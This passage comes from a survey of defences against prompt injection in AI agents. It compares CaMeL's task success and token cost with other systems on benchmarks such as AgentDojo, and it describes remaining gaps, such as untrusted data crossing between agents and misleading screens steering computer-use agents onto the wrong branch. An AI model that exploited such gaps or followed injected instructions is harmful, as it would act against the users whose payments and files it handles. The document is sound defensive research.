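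This protection holds for a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it can fail in a group of agents, even if each one uses CaMeL, because one agent's untrusted data can end up in another agent's instructions. They restored the protection by keeping instructions and data separate when agents communicate. Their version completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models.

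#### Task success and cost

CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for such agents, show no successful attacks with GPT-4o. The agent completed 53.6 per cent of ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, measured 83 per cent for GPT-4o without a defence, but they couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so the two figures come from different experiments. The median task also took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL. (Tokens are the pieces of text that language models process and that developers usually pay for.)

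*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a later test of an adapted version of CaMeL. That version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may have lowered CaMeL's score, but other researchers have also found that CaMeL greatly reduces task completion.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with two language models, each with and without its policy checks. They ran each of 16 banking tasks three times. The table gives the number of completed runs when there was no attack.

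| Language model | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |

Switching on the checks reduced the number of completed runs by 14 with one model and 16 with the other, while changing the model made a difference of two at most. But the experiment counted successes, and two models can complete the same number of tasks with different actions, so the results don't show that the choice of model hardly matters to what the agent does. The results are also imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks.

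The checks can block legitimate tasks, because many of these depend on untrusted information. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, a strict policy will block the payment because the payment details come from that file. Garby and colleagues' own agent can mark a particular use of such data as acceptable, but only while it is writing its program, before it reads anything from outside. With GPT-5.2 it completed 36 of 48 runs. Across three models, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task where the user had told the agent to follow a file's payment instructions. However, a network now selects which uses of untrusted data to allow, so the agent's safety depends partly on how accurate those selections are.

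*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest loss in task success for FIDES, another design that tracks where information comes from. The FIDES planner chooses one step at a time, and the system hides untrusted results from it.

#### What data can still influence

Fixing the steps in advance is enough to stop many attacks. In the banking tests, Garby and colleagues judged that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step the agent's program would never contain. In the other 47, the program's own steps could do the harm if they ran with the wrong values.

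For those cases the policies have to work, and *SPA* (2026) points out that such guarantees depend on people writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information, and note that CaMeL has no theorem comparable to theirs. Nikolaou and colleagues add a model checker that examines the whole program before it runs. It can enforce rules that CaMeL's checks on individual tool calls can't easily express, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every ticket it opens.

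Untrusted data has more influence when the program has more branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for many possible screens. Its programs had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Four two-way branches in a row allow at most 16 paths, while 40 allow about $10^{12}$. The planning model wrote every path in advance, but what appears on the screen determines which one the agent follows.

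The adapted system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models, and improved the performance of some smaller ones. Its steps remained fixed, but misleading content on the screen could still make it take the wrong branch. Policies are harder to write for such an agent, because a click may log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is under the cursor. Foerster and colleagues tested cross-checks, such as using a second vision model to check the first one's output. They expect any defence against misleading observations in this setting to be probabilistic, unlike the guarantee that the agent can't add a step.
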